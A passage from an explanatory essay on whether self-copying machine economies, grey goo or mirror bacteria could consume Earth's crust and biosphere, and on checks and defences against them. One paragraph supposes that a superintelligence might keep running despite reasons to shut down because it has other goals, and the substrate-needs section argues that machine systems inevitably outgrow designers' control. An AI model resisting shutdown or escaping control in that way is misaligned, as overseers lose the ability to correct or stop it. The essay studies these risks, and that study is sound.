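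Nobody could get that sort of lead on Earth, because satellites photograph the whole surface and a missile can reach any point on it in under an hour. People have also managed shared resources without these technologies. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers could easily count each other's cows, and they expected to be neighbours for a long time.

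Countries deciding how fast to let robots multiply are in a harder position, because any country that doesn't hold back would, Binder expects, gain an advantage. A treaty would have to limit growth everywhere and let each side check that the others comply.

Even if property rights hold, they might not save much of the crust. They remove the reason to hurry, and so prevent the waste that Hanson describes. An owner who knows that a deposit is safe can take the time to extract all of it, and trade lets each owner specialise in what it extracts best. Secure ownership could therefore make conversion slower but more complete. It protects a forest only if the owner wants the forest and can keep it when a machine economy offers to buy it.

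### Substrate-needs convergence

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the researcher Remmelt Ellen have gone furthest in arguing that competition would make machines a threat to life. According to their theory of "substrate-needs convergence", any self-sufficient machine ecosystem will evolve to expand and will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals its designers gave it. The introduction to a series of posts on the theory, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, presents not building such a system as the only way, even in principle, to avoid this outcome.

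*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps. No system can fully predict the effects of its actions. When machinery repairs, upgrades or copies itself, some of the changes will be unforeseen, and a few will make parts of the system more likely to grow. Selection favours those parts. Suppressing them always takes more control than any system can have, so they gradually replace the rest. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions, and machines have the competitive advantage, so life eventually disappears as a side effect.

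The first steps are reasonable. Readers of the summary mostly objected to the fifth, about control, and its defenders agreed that this was the crux. The summary leaves a proof of that step out of scope and offers a comparison with two physical systems instead. In a gas, the random motions of the molecules average out, so the pressure can be predicted without tracking each one. When three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in their starting positions grows until predictions of their paths are useless. If a machine economy is more like the three bodies, small errors could defeat any amount of planning.

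One reader answered that people already run complicated systems with low failure rates, by keeping backups and not pushing everything to its limits, and that intelligence should make this easier. A defender of the theory cited a Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes of the same model had led to closer scrutiny. But that failure didn't spread to other aircraft. To do the damage the theory predicts, an error has to be copied, help its carriers multiply, and stay undetected. Controls tend to leave behind the errors they can't detect, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. That makes perfect control unlikely, but it doesn't show that control must fail.

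Another reader suspected that the argument held only over infinite time. The summary's author denied this, and Landry has estimated that the process would take under 500 years, but that is a guess about machinery nobody has built. A third objection was that a superintelligence that truly cared about people would work this out and shut itself down. The defenders answered that it might also have other goals, which would give it a reason to keep running.

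I think the claim about incompatible conditions is weaker than it appears in the summary, at least as an effect of selection. Making chips takes heat and chemicals that would kill a person, but a factory needs them only inside its walls. Selection would favor a line of machines that improved its own surroundings, much as it favors beavers that build dams. A line that improved the whole atmosphere would gain no such advantage, because it would do all the work while its rivals got most of the benefit.

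Waste is a more likely route to the same end. Suppose the economy that uses all the sunlight, at about 6 × 10¹⁸ kg, consisted of iron that electric smelters had extracted from oxide ore. Smelting that much iron would release about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ kg of oxygen, more than twice what the air holds now. Forests would burn far more readily long before that point. The extra oxygen would be bad for steel too, but continued smelting would produce it even if no machine benefited and no evolution occurred.

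Competition might drive the machines to consume even the last pockets of life, however small. According to the summary, selection acts on every part of the system all the time, so there is no obvious reason for any place to stay off limits. Tilman's rule supports this argument, since a competitor that can survive on less has its advantage where resources are scarce. The argument assumes that such a competitor arises and can reach the remaining life. Some microbes live three kilometres down in solid rock, and machines would need thousands of years to dig through all the rock to that depth.

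## Whether a replicator could be built that does not evolve

The rival lines of machines in the last few sections all differed in ways that they passed on to their copies. The reply's first premise is that a self-copying economy can't avoid such differences. Living things can't avoid them, but machines might, because they copy digital files, which engineers already know how to copy almost perfectly.

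### Copies and master copies

A cell has no master copy of its genes. When it copies its DNA, enzymes compare each new letter with the one opposite it on the old strand and replace most of the mismatches. Any mistake they miss stays in the DNA, and the next round of copying reproduces it as if it were correct. Ellery and Eiben's paper on self-copying machines for the Moon, *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, gives an error rate for human DNA of about one letter in 100 million. At that rate, a copy of the human genome, which has three billion letters, would contain about 30 mistakes.

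A factory could keep its plans in a file, with a short check value calculated from the whole file. Before starting work, a daughter factory would recalculate the value from the file it had received. If the values differed, it would delete the file and fetch another. It could also fetch the file from a master copy instead of its parent, so the plans in the fiftieth generation would be as close to the original as those in the first.

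A 128-bit check has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A randomly damaged file therefore has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of producing the right value anyway. Turning the Earth into one-tonne factories takes about 6 × 10²¹ copies. Even if every copy arrived damaged, the expected number of undetected errors would be

6 × 10²¹ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷

A 32-bit check has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the same calculation gives about 10¹² undetected errors. Most of those would break the factory or make no difference, but a few in a trillion might produce variation that selection could act on. The longer check adds only 12 bytes.

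Smaller machines need a longer check because there are more of them. About 4 × 10⁴² of Freitas's smallest specks would equal the Earth's mass, and on the same assumptions a 128-bit check would miss about 10,000 errors. A 256-bit check would reduce that number to about 3 × 10⁻³⁵.

These figures assume that the damage is random, so they don't apply to a file deliberately designed to pass. MD5, a once-standard 128-bit check, failed this way. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced pairs of different files with the same MD5 value, and by 2012 the makers of the spying program Flame had used the weakness to forge a Microsoft signature. The calculation also assumes that the stored check value is correct and, above all, that the checker works and every factory always uses it. If the checkers accepted everything, all 6 × 10²¹ damaged copies would get through.

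### The error threshold

Without a check that rejects bad copies, errors can accumulate. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be for selection to preserve a set of instructions. Let *L* be the number of letters or bits in the instructions, *μ* the chance of an error in each, and *s* how many times faster the best version copies than the average of the others. A copy has no errors with probability (1 − *μ*)^*L*, so the best version can hold its place only if *s*(1 − *μ*)^*L* is greater than 1. When *μ* is small, this means

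*L* < ln *s* / *μ*

This limit is called the error threshold. At an error rate of 1% per letter, a version that copies 2.7 times faster than the rest can be at most about 100 letters long. Copying 100 times faster raises the limit only to about 460. For molecules without proofreading, *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives a limit of 100 to 1,000 units. The limit creates a well-known puzzle about the origin of life, because accurate copying requires enzymes whose instructions are too long for inaccurate copying to preserve.

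The limit on the error rate is somewhat higher when some errors are harmless. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, simulated 10,000 RNA molecules, each 76 letters long. Molecules with the right shape copied ten times faster than the others. Eigen's formula predicts that the population would lose that shape at an error rate of about 3% per letter. The shape survived until the rate reached 4.5% to 4.8%, because about 40% of single changes left it intact.

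Plans for a machine economy would be much longer. Suppose they take up a trillion bits, and factories with the correct plans copy twice as fast as the others. According to Ellery and Eiben, space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in a billion. At that rate, selection could preserve plans of up to about 700 million bits, so copying errors would soon ruin the trillion-bit plans. Selection could easily preserve them at one wrong bit in 10¹⁵, a rate Ellery and Eiben call desirable.

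But one copy in a thousand would still contain an error, and converting the Earth would produce about 6 × 10¹⁸ altered sets of plans. Keeping the error rate below the error threshold makes evolution possible, because selection can only act on plans that last long enough to be inherited. To stop evolution, the machines would also have to find and reject the rare bad copies.

Crossing the threshold does not necessarily kill the population either. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann explain in *Quasispecies Made Simple* (2005) that a less productive type can replace the best one if errors harm it less. In one of their examples, the better type leaves three offspring and the other leaves two, but the better type loses twice as large a share of its offspring to errors. Once the better type loses more than half of its offspring, the other type takes over, and the population keeps growing until that type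 also loses half of its offspring. A machine economy with too many errors might similarly lose its best design and continue with a cruder one.

Eigen's formula is also only a rough guide to factories. According to *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017), it applies only when one version is best and all the others are equally good. This model also leaves out fatal errors, according to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*. Many errors in a factory's control program would be fatal, removing the altered plans along with the factory.

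### Errors in the tools

A replicator whose design files contain no errors can still build faulty machines. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) compares self-copying space probes with ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so a faulty one can build even faultier ones. In models from the 1970s, the error rate settles at a steady level if ribosomes are accurate enough, but otherwise keeps rising until the cell can no longer make proteins. Living cells are normally accurate enough to keep the rate steady.

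Probes could have the same problem even if their software never changed, because cutting, weighing and welding are never exact. Even with a correct blueprint, a factory robot with a bent arm might not build straight arms for other robots.

Kowald illustrates this with a model in which each generation of probes works only 95% as well as the last. After *n* generations, a probe's condition *S* is 0.95ⁿ, and the time in years it takes to build a copy is

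*T* = 425 / (*S* − 0.1)

The first copy takes 500 years, and copying fails completely when the condition falls below 0.1, which happens after 45 generations. If stars are five light years apart and the probes fly at 1% of the speed of light, they cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000, and they never get beyond 225 light years.

The model assumes that nobody corrects the decline, which is the point in dispute. Kowald calls it a toy model and concedes that engineers could in principle build a probe that never wore out in this way. His main argument is that builders who live for a few centuries, or even a few thousand years, would accept a probe that eventually fails, because inspection takes time and equipment and they would rather have results sooner than have probes that copy themselves forever.

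This is a reasonable explanation for why there might be no probes nearby, but it offers much less protection on Earth, which the machines could fill in far fewer generations. The slowdown would keep them from converting the crust, but it might not save the biosphere. If each one-tonne machine built two copies, the 45th generation would weigh about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ kg, or seven times Freitas's estimate of the mass of all life on Earth. In Kowald's model, those 45 generations would take about 600 years if the first copy took one year.

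A factory can also correct its tools without an accurate parent. Toolmakers have long made flat surfaces without already having one, by scraping three metal plates until every pair fits together. Two plates could fit with one bulging into a hollow in the other, but three can fit in every pairing only if all of them are flat. To check lengths, a factory could use the wavelength of a particular laser, which is the same in every generation. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), a blog post, argues more generally that physical errors call for measurement and testing, while errors in information call for coding.

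### Keeping the machines dependent

To prevent runaway evolution, designers could go further than checking files and keep the instructions out of the machines. In a design that Freitas and Merkle describe, tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling in number until the surfaces are full. An outside computer sends a signal for every movement, so no arm has a blueprint that it could pass on in altered form, and the arms stop if the signal stops.

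The same arms need power and finished parts from outside. Engineers call such supplies "vitamins" because the machine needs them but can't make them. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) asks whether anyone has worked out a complete process for turning asteroid rock into finished iron parts without supplies from Earth, and whether there is an inorganic way to insulate wires. Until someone solves problems like these, self-copying machines will depend on a supplier whether or not their designers want them to, and that dependence could be an early safeguard.

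Biologists have engineered bacteria to depend on an ingredient they cannot make. In 2015 Farren Isaacs's group at Yale reported strains of *E. coli* that needed an artificial amino acid to live. Among about 10¹¹ cells, the group found none that could survive without it, even though the bacteria mutated freely. A large machine economy might escape such a dependence in a way bacteria cannot, by working out how to make the missing ingredient.

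The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, combined several of these ideas in guidelines drafted in 1999 and 2000, with Freitas and Merkle among the contributors. According to the guidelines, replicators should not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment and should copy any information without errors. Designers should also consider artificial vitamins, broadcast instructions, built-in termination dates and records for tracing each machine.

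The guidelines also recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error turns the whole design into nonsense. Without encryption, one wrong bit might make a wheel slightly wider, and selection could favour the wider wheel. The physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting of the proposals and wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defence against viruses. He also thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", though people could relax them later.

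Another option is a limit on the number of generations. Freitas and Merkle describe replicators that each build a fixed number of copies and then switch to other work. If each builds two, a single machine leads to a total of seven after two generations and about two million after 20. Without another safeguard against errors, though, a single machine with a faulty count could start a line that never stopped replicating.

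### Should lunar machines evolve?

Ellery and Eiben had to choose among these safeguards for a machine that would build copies of itself from lunar rock. Each machine would build two more per generation, giving about two million after 13 generations. They consider making all the machines in a central factory, rationing two sets of materials, fixing what the machines can learn, preventing them from sending messages to one another, and correcting errors in the machines' plans.

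Cutting off either of two supplies would stop machines on the Moon from copying themselves further. The first is sodium and chlorine from Earth, which the machines need to make magnets, glass and silicone. The Moon has very little of either. The second is a group of metals, including tungsten and cobalt, from asteroid remains near the lunar south pole. But Ellery and Eiben note that withholding sodium and chlorine wouldn't work on Mars, and it would be useless on Earth, where machines could get both from the sea.

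Ellery and Eiben reject central production because it gives up most of the benefit of machines that copy themselves. Error correction takes far fewer resources. One code they discuss, common in spacecraft, adds 32 bytes to every 223 bytes of data and can repair up to 16 damaged bytes in each block. Engineers can apply several codes in layers, and Ellery and Eiben report that the error rate falls exponentially while the resources needed rise only linearly.

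The case for letting the machines evolve is that evolution can produce good designs. Ellery had evolved a planetary rover's chassis on a computer, using software that favoured the designs that could pull hardest. Eiben had proposed EvoSphere, a system in which rob designs mix and change freely but only one central workshop can build the robots, so people can stop the process by closing the workshop. Ellery and Eiben suggest that designers might similarly shape the evolution of lunar machines by deciding what counts as success.

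However, failed designs would litter the Moon and waste scarce materials unless other machines collected them. More importantly, nobody knows how to build such a test of success into a machine that copies itself in the open. Ellery and Eiben doubt that people could fully control the process, and warn that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it gives a false sense of safety.

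They are less clear about whether error correction would stop evolution or only slow it. The distinction hardly matters for their own project. Even if all two million copies arrived damaged, the expected number missed by a 32-bit check would be 0.0005, provided every machine used the check.

### Manufacturing without free-living machines

Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that nobody needs a free-living replicator. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler summed up their argument that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't copy themselves. A small factory could use machines fixed in place, take in purified chemicals and receive its designs from outside. It could make the parts of another factory without being able to move, feed on plants or store its own designs.

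This argument is strong for ordinary manufacturing, because a machine that had to find and digest its own feedstock would carry a lot of equipment that a fixed factory wouldn't need. Phoenix and Drexler also thought that anyone who wanted to do harm could build other weapons more easily than grey goo.

The argument applies much less to an economy of mines and factories. The machines in Alexander's loop are a free-living replicator only as a group, and investors would have good reason to automate one industry after another. The whole economy could then grow without people, even if every factory depended on deliveries of materials and broadcasts of designs, because other machines would provide both.

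### Broken checks and cancer

An altered set of plans is much more likely to get past a broken checker than to match a 128-bit value by chance. Suppose a checker gets stuck on "accept" once in a billion copies, one copy in a thousand arrives damaged, and one damaged file in a million produces a working factory that no longer checks anything. The chance of all three happening together is 10⁻¹⁸ per copy. Converting the Earth into one-tonne factories would then produce about 6,000 lines of factories without a checker.

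These rates are only for illustration. If three separate checkers had to approve every file, and they failed independently, the expected number would fall from 6,000 to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The danger is that identical checkers might not fail independently. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two guidance computers so that one could take over from the other. Both ran the same software, and the same error shut them down less than a tenth of a second apart.

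A factory that skipped the digital check would gain almost nothing, because the check takes very little energy. Skipping physical inspection could let it copy itself noticeably faster, but the plans would include the rule to inspect, so a reliable digital check would also preserve that rule.

Cancer shows what can happen when controls fail. Human cells repair their DNA, stop dividing if it is badly damaged and may kill themselves if they can't fix it. Many can divide only about 50 times, because the ends of their chromosomes get shorter with each division. A cancer develops as a line of cells loses several of these controls, often one at a time, which lets it keep multiplying. Most cancers switch on an enzyme that rebuilds the chromosome ends. Ellery and Eiben suggest giving their machines a generation counter modelled on chromosome ends, and this counter would need better protection than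 cells give theirs.

Such controls can be strengthened. Whales have roughly a thousand times as many cells as people but don't get a thousand times as much cancer. Elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, whereas people have one.

A factory that lost its digital checker would also differ from a cancer cell because the loss would not speed up its copying and might even harm it. *Cancer quasispecies and stem-like adaptive aneuploidy* applies Eigen's threshold, the error rate above which a line can't stay the same for long, to cancer cells. At one wrong bit in a billion, a factory without checks would pass on about a thousand errors in every trillion-bit set of plans, and its line would probably soon die out. A line that copied accurately enough to pass on only an occasional change without the check would be more dangerous.

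### Changes made on purpose

An economy that never changed its plans would have trouble converting the Earth, because it would need new designs once the good copper ore ran out. Ellery and Eiben face a version of this problem even with their simple lunar machines. They want to make the settings of the machines' electronic circuits permanent so that the machines can't learn, but each circuit comes out slightly different and needs some adjustment.

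An economy that redesigned itself would introduce variation deliberately, and error checks would not stop it, because they confirm only that a file matches an approved version, not that the approved version is a good design. A factory with little copper might get approval for aluminium motors, while one beside the sea might change its pumps. After enough changes, the two factories might no longer be able to use each other's parts.

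Their aims could diverge too. Suppose each site can improve its own methods and is judged by how much steel it delivers. One site finds that it can deliver more by taking its neighbour's steel than by mining. If other sites copy this method, theft spreads, and the neighbour might divert robots to guard its stores. Parasites and arms races could therefore appear even if every file were copied perfectly.

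This kind of variation doesn't have to lead to enemies. Designers can test a change before they approve it, send it to every factory, and withdraw it if it causes trouble. Natural selection can do none of this. But designers would need to notice the trouble, and sites that tested less might grow faster. So the first premise is wrong about machines with fixed, well-checked plans, but probably right about an economy that could adapt well enough to use most of the crust, unless something kept its parts working together.

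### A single controller

Nick Bostrom uses *singleton* for a world with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a government, an AI system or any other body that can settle disputes and prevent threats to its rule. In *The Future of Human Evolution* he argues that such global coordination might be the only way to stop evolution from eliminating what people value. The agency could police a machine economy by approving every design change and destroying any line of machines that changed without permission.

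The controller would have to find new variants before they became numerous. If a variant doubled every eight months, yearly inspections of every site would catch it before it tripled. If it doubled every week, it could double 52 times between yearly inspections, enough in principle to grow from one tonne to more than 10¹⁵ tonnes. Monthly inspections would catch it at about 20 tonnes. The controller would also need to track where all the metal and energy went, and to have enough force everywhere to shut down a site that resisted.

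The Earth is small enough that a controller's local branches could check their decisions with one another almost at once. A signal can reach the far side of the planet in about a tenth of a second, whereas a controller spread across the galaxy would have to wait tens of thousands of years for an answer. Branches running identical software could still come to different conclusions if they learned from different experiences, so the controller would have to monitor them as carefully as it monitored the factories.

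It would also need control over the whole planet. A country or company outside its authority could build a different line of machines, which might be too strong to suppress by the time the two lines met. Someone who stole the keys that authorise new designs could change every factory at once, which would be worse than anything a copying error could do.

If the controller succeeded, the result would depend on its goals. It could make every factory leave the forests alone. But if it aimed to convert the Earth, it would be removing the parasites and predators that were supposed to stop the conversion.

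## Whether enemies would arrive in time

Machines might acquire enemies through copying errors, deliberate changes or the work of people. These enemies could stop a conversion only if they appeared and multiplied before the machines finished it.

Let the machines outweigh their enemies *r* times when the enemies first appear, and let the enemies double *q* times as often as the machines. After *n* machine doublings, the machines have grown 2ⁿ times and the enemies 2^(*qn*) times, so the two weigh the same when

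*n* = log₂ *r* / (*q* − 1)

Enemies catch up when their total weight equals that of the machines. This is only a rough measure of success, but the honest robots in the steel loop stopped increasing at about that point. Enemies that start at a millionth of the machines' weight and double twice as often catch up after 20 machine doublings. If they double only 10% more often, they need about 200, which is more than any conversion of the Earth would take. Enemies that double no faster than the machines can't catch up until something else slows the machines down.

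At one doubling a year, 20 doublings take 20 years. A machine economy that started at today's scale would be using all the sunlight the Earth absorbs after about 13 years, and it would still outweigh enemies that had appeared on the first day by 120 to one. The enemies would probably be too late to save the forests, but they would be early enough to save most of the crust, which would take thousands of years to convert. At one doubling a week, the economy would be using all that sunlight in three months.

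Grey goo that started from one of Freitas's specks and copied itself every 1,000 seconds would reach the heat limit in a little over a day. If the surface stayed at 300 K, that limit would slow the rest of the conversion to about seven months. Most of the time for enemies to arrive would therefore come after the goo had stopped doubling freely.

### Leaving enemies behind

A plant or animal that people carry to a new continent often leaves its diseases and predators behind. Ecologists call this advantage *enemy release*. In 2003, Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared 473 European plants that had spread to the United States with the same species in Europe. On average, 84% fewer kinds of fungus and 24% fewer kinds of virus infected each species in its new home. That same year, Mark Torchin and colleagues found that introduced animals had about half as many kinds of parasite as they did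 in their native ranges.

It is less clear how much this helps the newcomers. A 2006 meta-analysis by Hong Liu and Peter Stiling found that introduced plants had fewer kinds of plant-eating insects than in their native ranges, especially specialists, but suffered only marginally less damage. Too few studies had looked at whole plant populations to show whether this made the populations grow. Robert Colautti and colleagues had pointed out in 2004 that every species loses some enemies when it moves, including species that never become a nuisance. In the studies they reviewed, newcomers generally suffered as much from enemies as their native neighbours did.

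A species' release from its enemies can also wear off. Jeffrey Diez and colleagues reported in 2010 that, among plants that had reached New Zealand at different times, soil organisms did more harm to the species that had been there longest.

These newcomers were made of the same substances as their neighbours, so local fungi and insects needed only small changes to attack them. A steel machine would give local organisms much less to feed on. Some bacteria speed up the corrosion of steel pipes, but an economy that doubled every year could replace a pipe long before the bacteria corroded through it.

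### Learning to eat something new

PET, the plastic in drinks bottles and polyester clothing, went into commercial production around 1950. In 2016 Shosuke Yoshida and colleagues reported that a bacterium they had found at a bottle-recycling site in Japan, *Ideonella sakaiensis*, could live on PET. At 30°C it broke down a thin PET film in about six weeks.

The 65 years in between don't measure how long the ability took to evolve, since nobody knows when the bacterium acquired it. Evolution had something to start from, because some enzymes that break down the waxy coating of leaves also attack PET slowly. But an enemy may give little protection even once it exists. The film was easier to digest than an ordinary bottle, and discarded bottles still pile up in landfills and the sea.

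According to a popular account, wood went undigested for much longer, because trees began putting lignin in it tens of millions of years before fungi evolved the enzymes to break lignin down. Dead trunks supposedly piled up in the meantime and became the coal of the Carboniferous period, about 359 to 299 million years ago. Genetic studies that dated the main fungal enzymes to around the end of the period seemed to support this account.

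In 2016, Matthew Nelsen and colleagues rejected the idea that coal accumulated because fungi had not yet evolved to digest lignin. Much of the coal came from lycopsids, trees made largely of bark with little lignin, and coal kept forming at similar rates when plants with more lignin replaced them. Fungi that digest lignin may also be older than the coal, and other fungi and bacteria can alter lignin with different enzymes. Nelsen's group thinks the coal accumulated because the tropics were wet and the land was sinking, which buried dead plants before they could rot. Their evidence makes wood a poor example of evolution taking millions of years to produce an enemy.

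Laboratory experiments give better-measured times. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of *E. coli* in a liquid that contained citrate, which the species normally can't eat when oxygen is present. One population began eating it after about 31,500 generations, or 15 years. In 2016 another group made citrate almost the only food available, and some of their bacteria began eating it within 12 generations. *E. coli* could already use citrate without oxygen, so the bacteria only had to switch on genes they already had. Digesting diamond or silicon machinery would probably require enzymes that no organism has.

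### Mirror bacteria

The best-studied replicator that might escape its enemies is the mirror bacterium, a hypothetical organism. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life makes its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has created one, and ordinary life could not evolve into one by small steps.

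*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the main warning about such cells, concluded that mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species with few natural predators and could cause lethal infections in many plants and animals. The paper appeared in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages, and some of its 38 authors had once hoped to create mirror bacteria.

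Ordinary viruses couldn't infect a mirror cell, because the cell couldn't read their genes. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, call viruses the most common cause of bacterial death, although grazers, which are single-celled hunters, seem to kill more *Prochlorococcus* than viruses do in the North Pacific. Grazers would also have trouble finding and digesting mirror cells, because they follow chemical traces to their prey and digest it with enzymes that fit ordinary molecules. Most of the poisons that bacteria use against one another wouldn't fit a mirror cell's molecules either.

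Immune systems also rely heavily on the shapes of molecules. In people, a fast first line of defence detects the invader and alerts a slower one that makes antibodies, so a failure of the first could disable both. Some defences, such as the corrosive chemicals inside certain immune cells, would still work. Cooper and Sweere compare the likely effect with inherited disorders that disable just one part of the immune system. These disorders kill at least 40% of patients despite intensive treatment.

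Food would be the mirror bacteria's main difficulty. Nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur are available in simple forms that have no handedness, but most natural sugars and amino acids would have the wrong handedness for them. They could live on carbon compounds that have no handedness, though they would probably grow more slowly than ordinary bacteria.

Mirror bacteria might spread despite growing slowly if their death rate fell by more than their growth rate. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond grow by 100% a day and die at the same rate, so their numbers stay level. If mirror bacteria grew by only 30% a day but lost 10%, they would double in under four days. But if half of the ordinary deaths came from causes unrelated to handedness, such as drying out, mirror bacteria would lose at least 50% a day and disappear. The danger therefore depends on what share of bacterial deaths enemies cause,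 which varies greatly from place to place.

Cooper and Sweere expect natural enemies to adapt too slowly. Mirror bacteria would benefit from the first day from any mutation that helped them use ordinary food, whereas ordinary predators would benefit from digesting mirror cells only once those cells were common. Grazers might eventually evolve to digest them, but a virus that could infect them is very unlikely to arise by natural selection.

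Machines would benefit from the same delay. Suppose the ability to eat machines gives an organism a useful advantage only once machines make up 1% of the food around it. If the machines kept doubling freely, they would then have fewer than seven doublings left, which would take about seven years, seven weeks or two hours at the three speeds. Goo at the heat limit would leave more time, because it would pass 1% within a few days and its enemies would then have most of the seven months to adapt.

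### The dispute over mirror bacteria

Critics have focused on food. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* reports a modelling study which found that mirror microbes would struggle outside the laboratory without a steady supply of mirror-image nutrients or a new way of feeding. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* also describes modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror ones in the wild. Other researchers replied that the work may underestimate the risk.

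Deepa Agashe, one of the 38 authors, agrees that mirror bacteria would have to compete with native bacteria for food that both could use. But The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* points out that photosynthetic mirror microbes would have less trouble, because neither sunlight nor carbon dioxide has a handedness.

Slides published by the US National Academies argue that a mirror pathogen would be ineffective because the molecules bacteria use to attack a host would not fit it in mirrored form. Cooper and Sweere reply that bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in its surfaces, and could do harm just by multiplying there. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that some ordinary bacteria have coats containing reversed amino acids. A vaccine based on one of these coats produced antibodies, so the immune system would have at least some defence.

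Researchers can investigate part of this without creating a mirror cell. Cooper and Sweere suggest studying how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients, which should indicate how well mirror bacteria would grow on ordinary ones.

Kate Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong evidence shows they would be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue because some could make useful drugs. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who works on such molecules, agreed that scientists should be cautious. But Zhu (2025) objected that the discussion had abruptly turned to hard limits on basic research. Adamala answered that pursuing mirror life isn't worth the risk (Smithsonian Magazine, *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life*).

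Funders have mostly sided with her. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several in the United States have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. The British funding agency UKRI took the milder step of adding the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Scientists also signed an appeal against mirror life at the Spirit of Asilomar conference in 2025. In March 2026, according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. Two of the 38 authors, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that this ability was 10 to 30 years away.

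A mining economy would have much of a mirror bacterium's protection from natural enemies. It would not share the bacterium's difficulty in finding food, because few living things compete for iron ore.

### Enemies on purpose

People can introduce an existing enemy instead of waiting for one to evolve. By the mid-1920s, prickly pear cactus had overrun about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. Scientists imported the eggs of *Cactoblastis*, a South American moth whose caterpillars eat the cactus, and began releasing the insects in 1926. Within about seven years, the caterpillars had destroyed most of the cactus.

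Such successes are uncommon. In a 2016 count of insects introduced to control insect pests, about a third became established and about a tenth gave satisfactory control. The moth also already existed, whereas someone would have to design an enemy for mirror bacteria or grey goo.

In The Debrief, Micah Hanks quotes the technical report on mirror bacteria as concluding that designed viruses could reduce the bacteria's maximum numbers but would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing the harm. A commenter on *Mirror phages*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, likewise says that the viruses might greatly reduce the bacteria in an area without eliminating them. Cooper and Sweere explain that a specialist predator in a well-mixed population runs short of prey before it can kill them all. Leaving survivors is a serious failing against an infection, but a large and lasting reduction in machines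 could save much of the biosphere.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed defending the Earth with tiny machines that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria. He called this an *active shield*, to distinguish it from a fixed wall. It would have to cope with anything an intelligent opponent could build, so its designers would need to start before the threat existed.

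Freitas made a more detailed case for such defences in 2000. He thought defenders would have three advantages while the goo was still multiplying. They could build and position their machines in advance. The goo would have to copy and protect itself at the same time, while defenders could concentrate on attacking. And wrecking a complicated machine usually takes less time and energy than building one.

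He preferred defenders that couldn't copy themselves. Let a defender take a time *t* to find and disable a machine of its own weight, and let the machines take a time *τ* to copy themselves. To hold a mass *M* of machines constant, the defenders then need a mass of

*M* × *t*/*τ*

If a tonne of defenders took a day to disable a tonne of machines, they could contain 365 times their own weight in machines that copied themselves yearly, or seven times their weight in machines that did so weekly. To contain goo that copied itself every 1,000 seconds, they would have to weigh 86 times as much as the goo. Freitas expected tiny defenders to need much less than 1,000 seconds for each machine, which would let them contain more than their own weight of this goo. But *t* includes the time spent searching, so it would rise as the goo became scarce.

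### How much warning?

Freitas hoped that waste heat would reveal the goo early, and recommended continuous infrared monitoring from satellites. But his calculation for airborne goo suggests that detection would give little warning. In it, solar-powered specks build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide in the air, and each copy takes about 45 minutes. Existing instruments could detect the specks once they blocked 1% of the sunlight, about three and a half hours before they blocked it all. Dust monitors might detect a hundred-millionth of the final amount, a million times less than the first method needs. By his equation, that would extend the warning to only about 14 hours.

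He proposes responding with a net of fibres one nanometre thick, with holes smaller than the specks. Defensive machines would carry pieces of it into the air from a million sites, 88 kg at each, and sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. The machines would have to be ready before the alarm, but a late sweep could still help. Once the specks shaded one another, they would no longer double and would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

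For goo on the ground, Freitas considered checking nearly every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. This would take about 10²¹ microscopic monitors, which together would occupy 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts. Even with a year between visits to each cell, the monitors could find goo quickly because it would spread to more cells as it multiplied. If one speck doubled every 1,000 seconds and each copy entered a different cell, about 22,000 cells would be infested after four hours, and a monitor would probably have visited one of them by then.

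None of this equipment exists, and goo could be designed to hide from it. Freitas thought the most dangerous attackers would multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start destroying living things. After that, the defenders' only remaining advantage would be their preparation.

### Joy's objection

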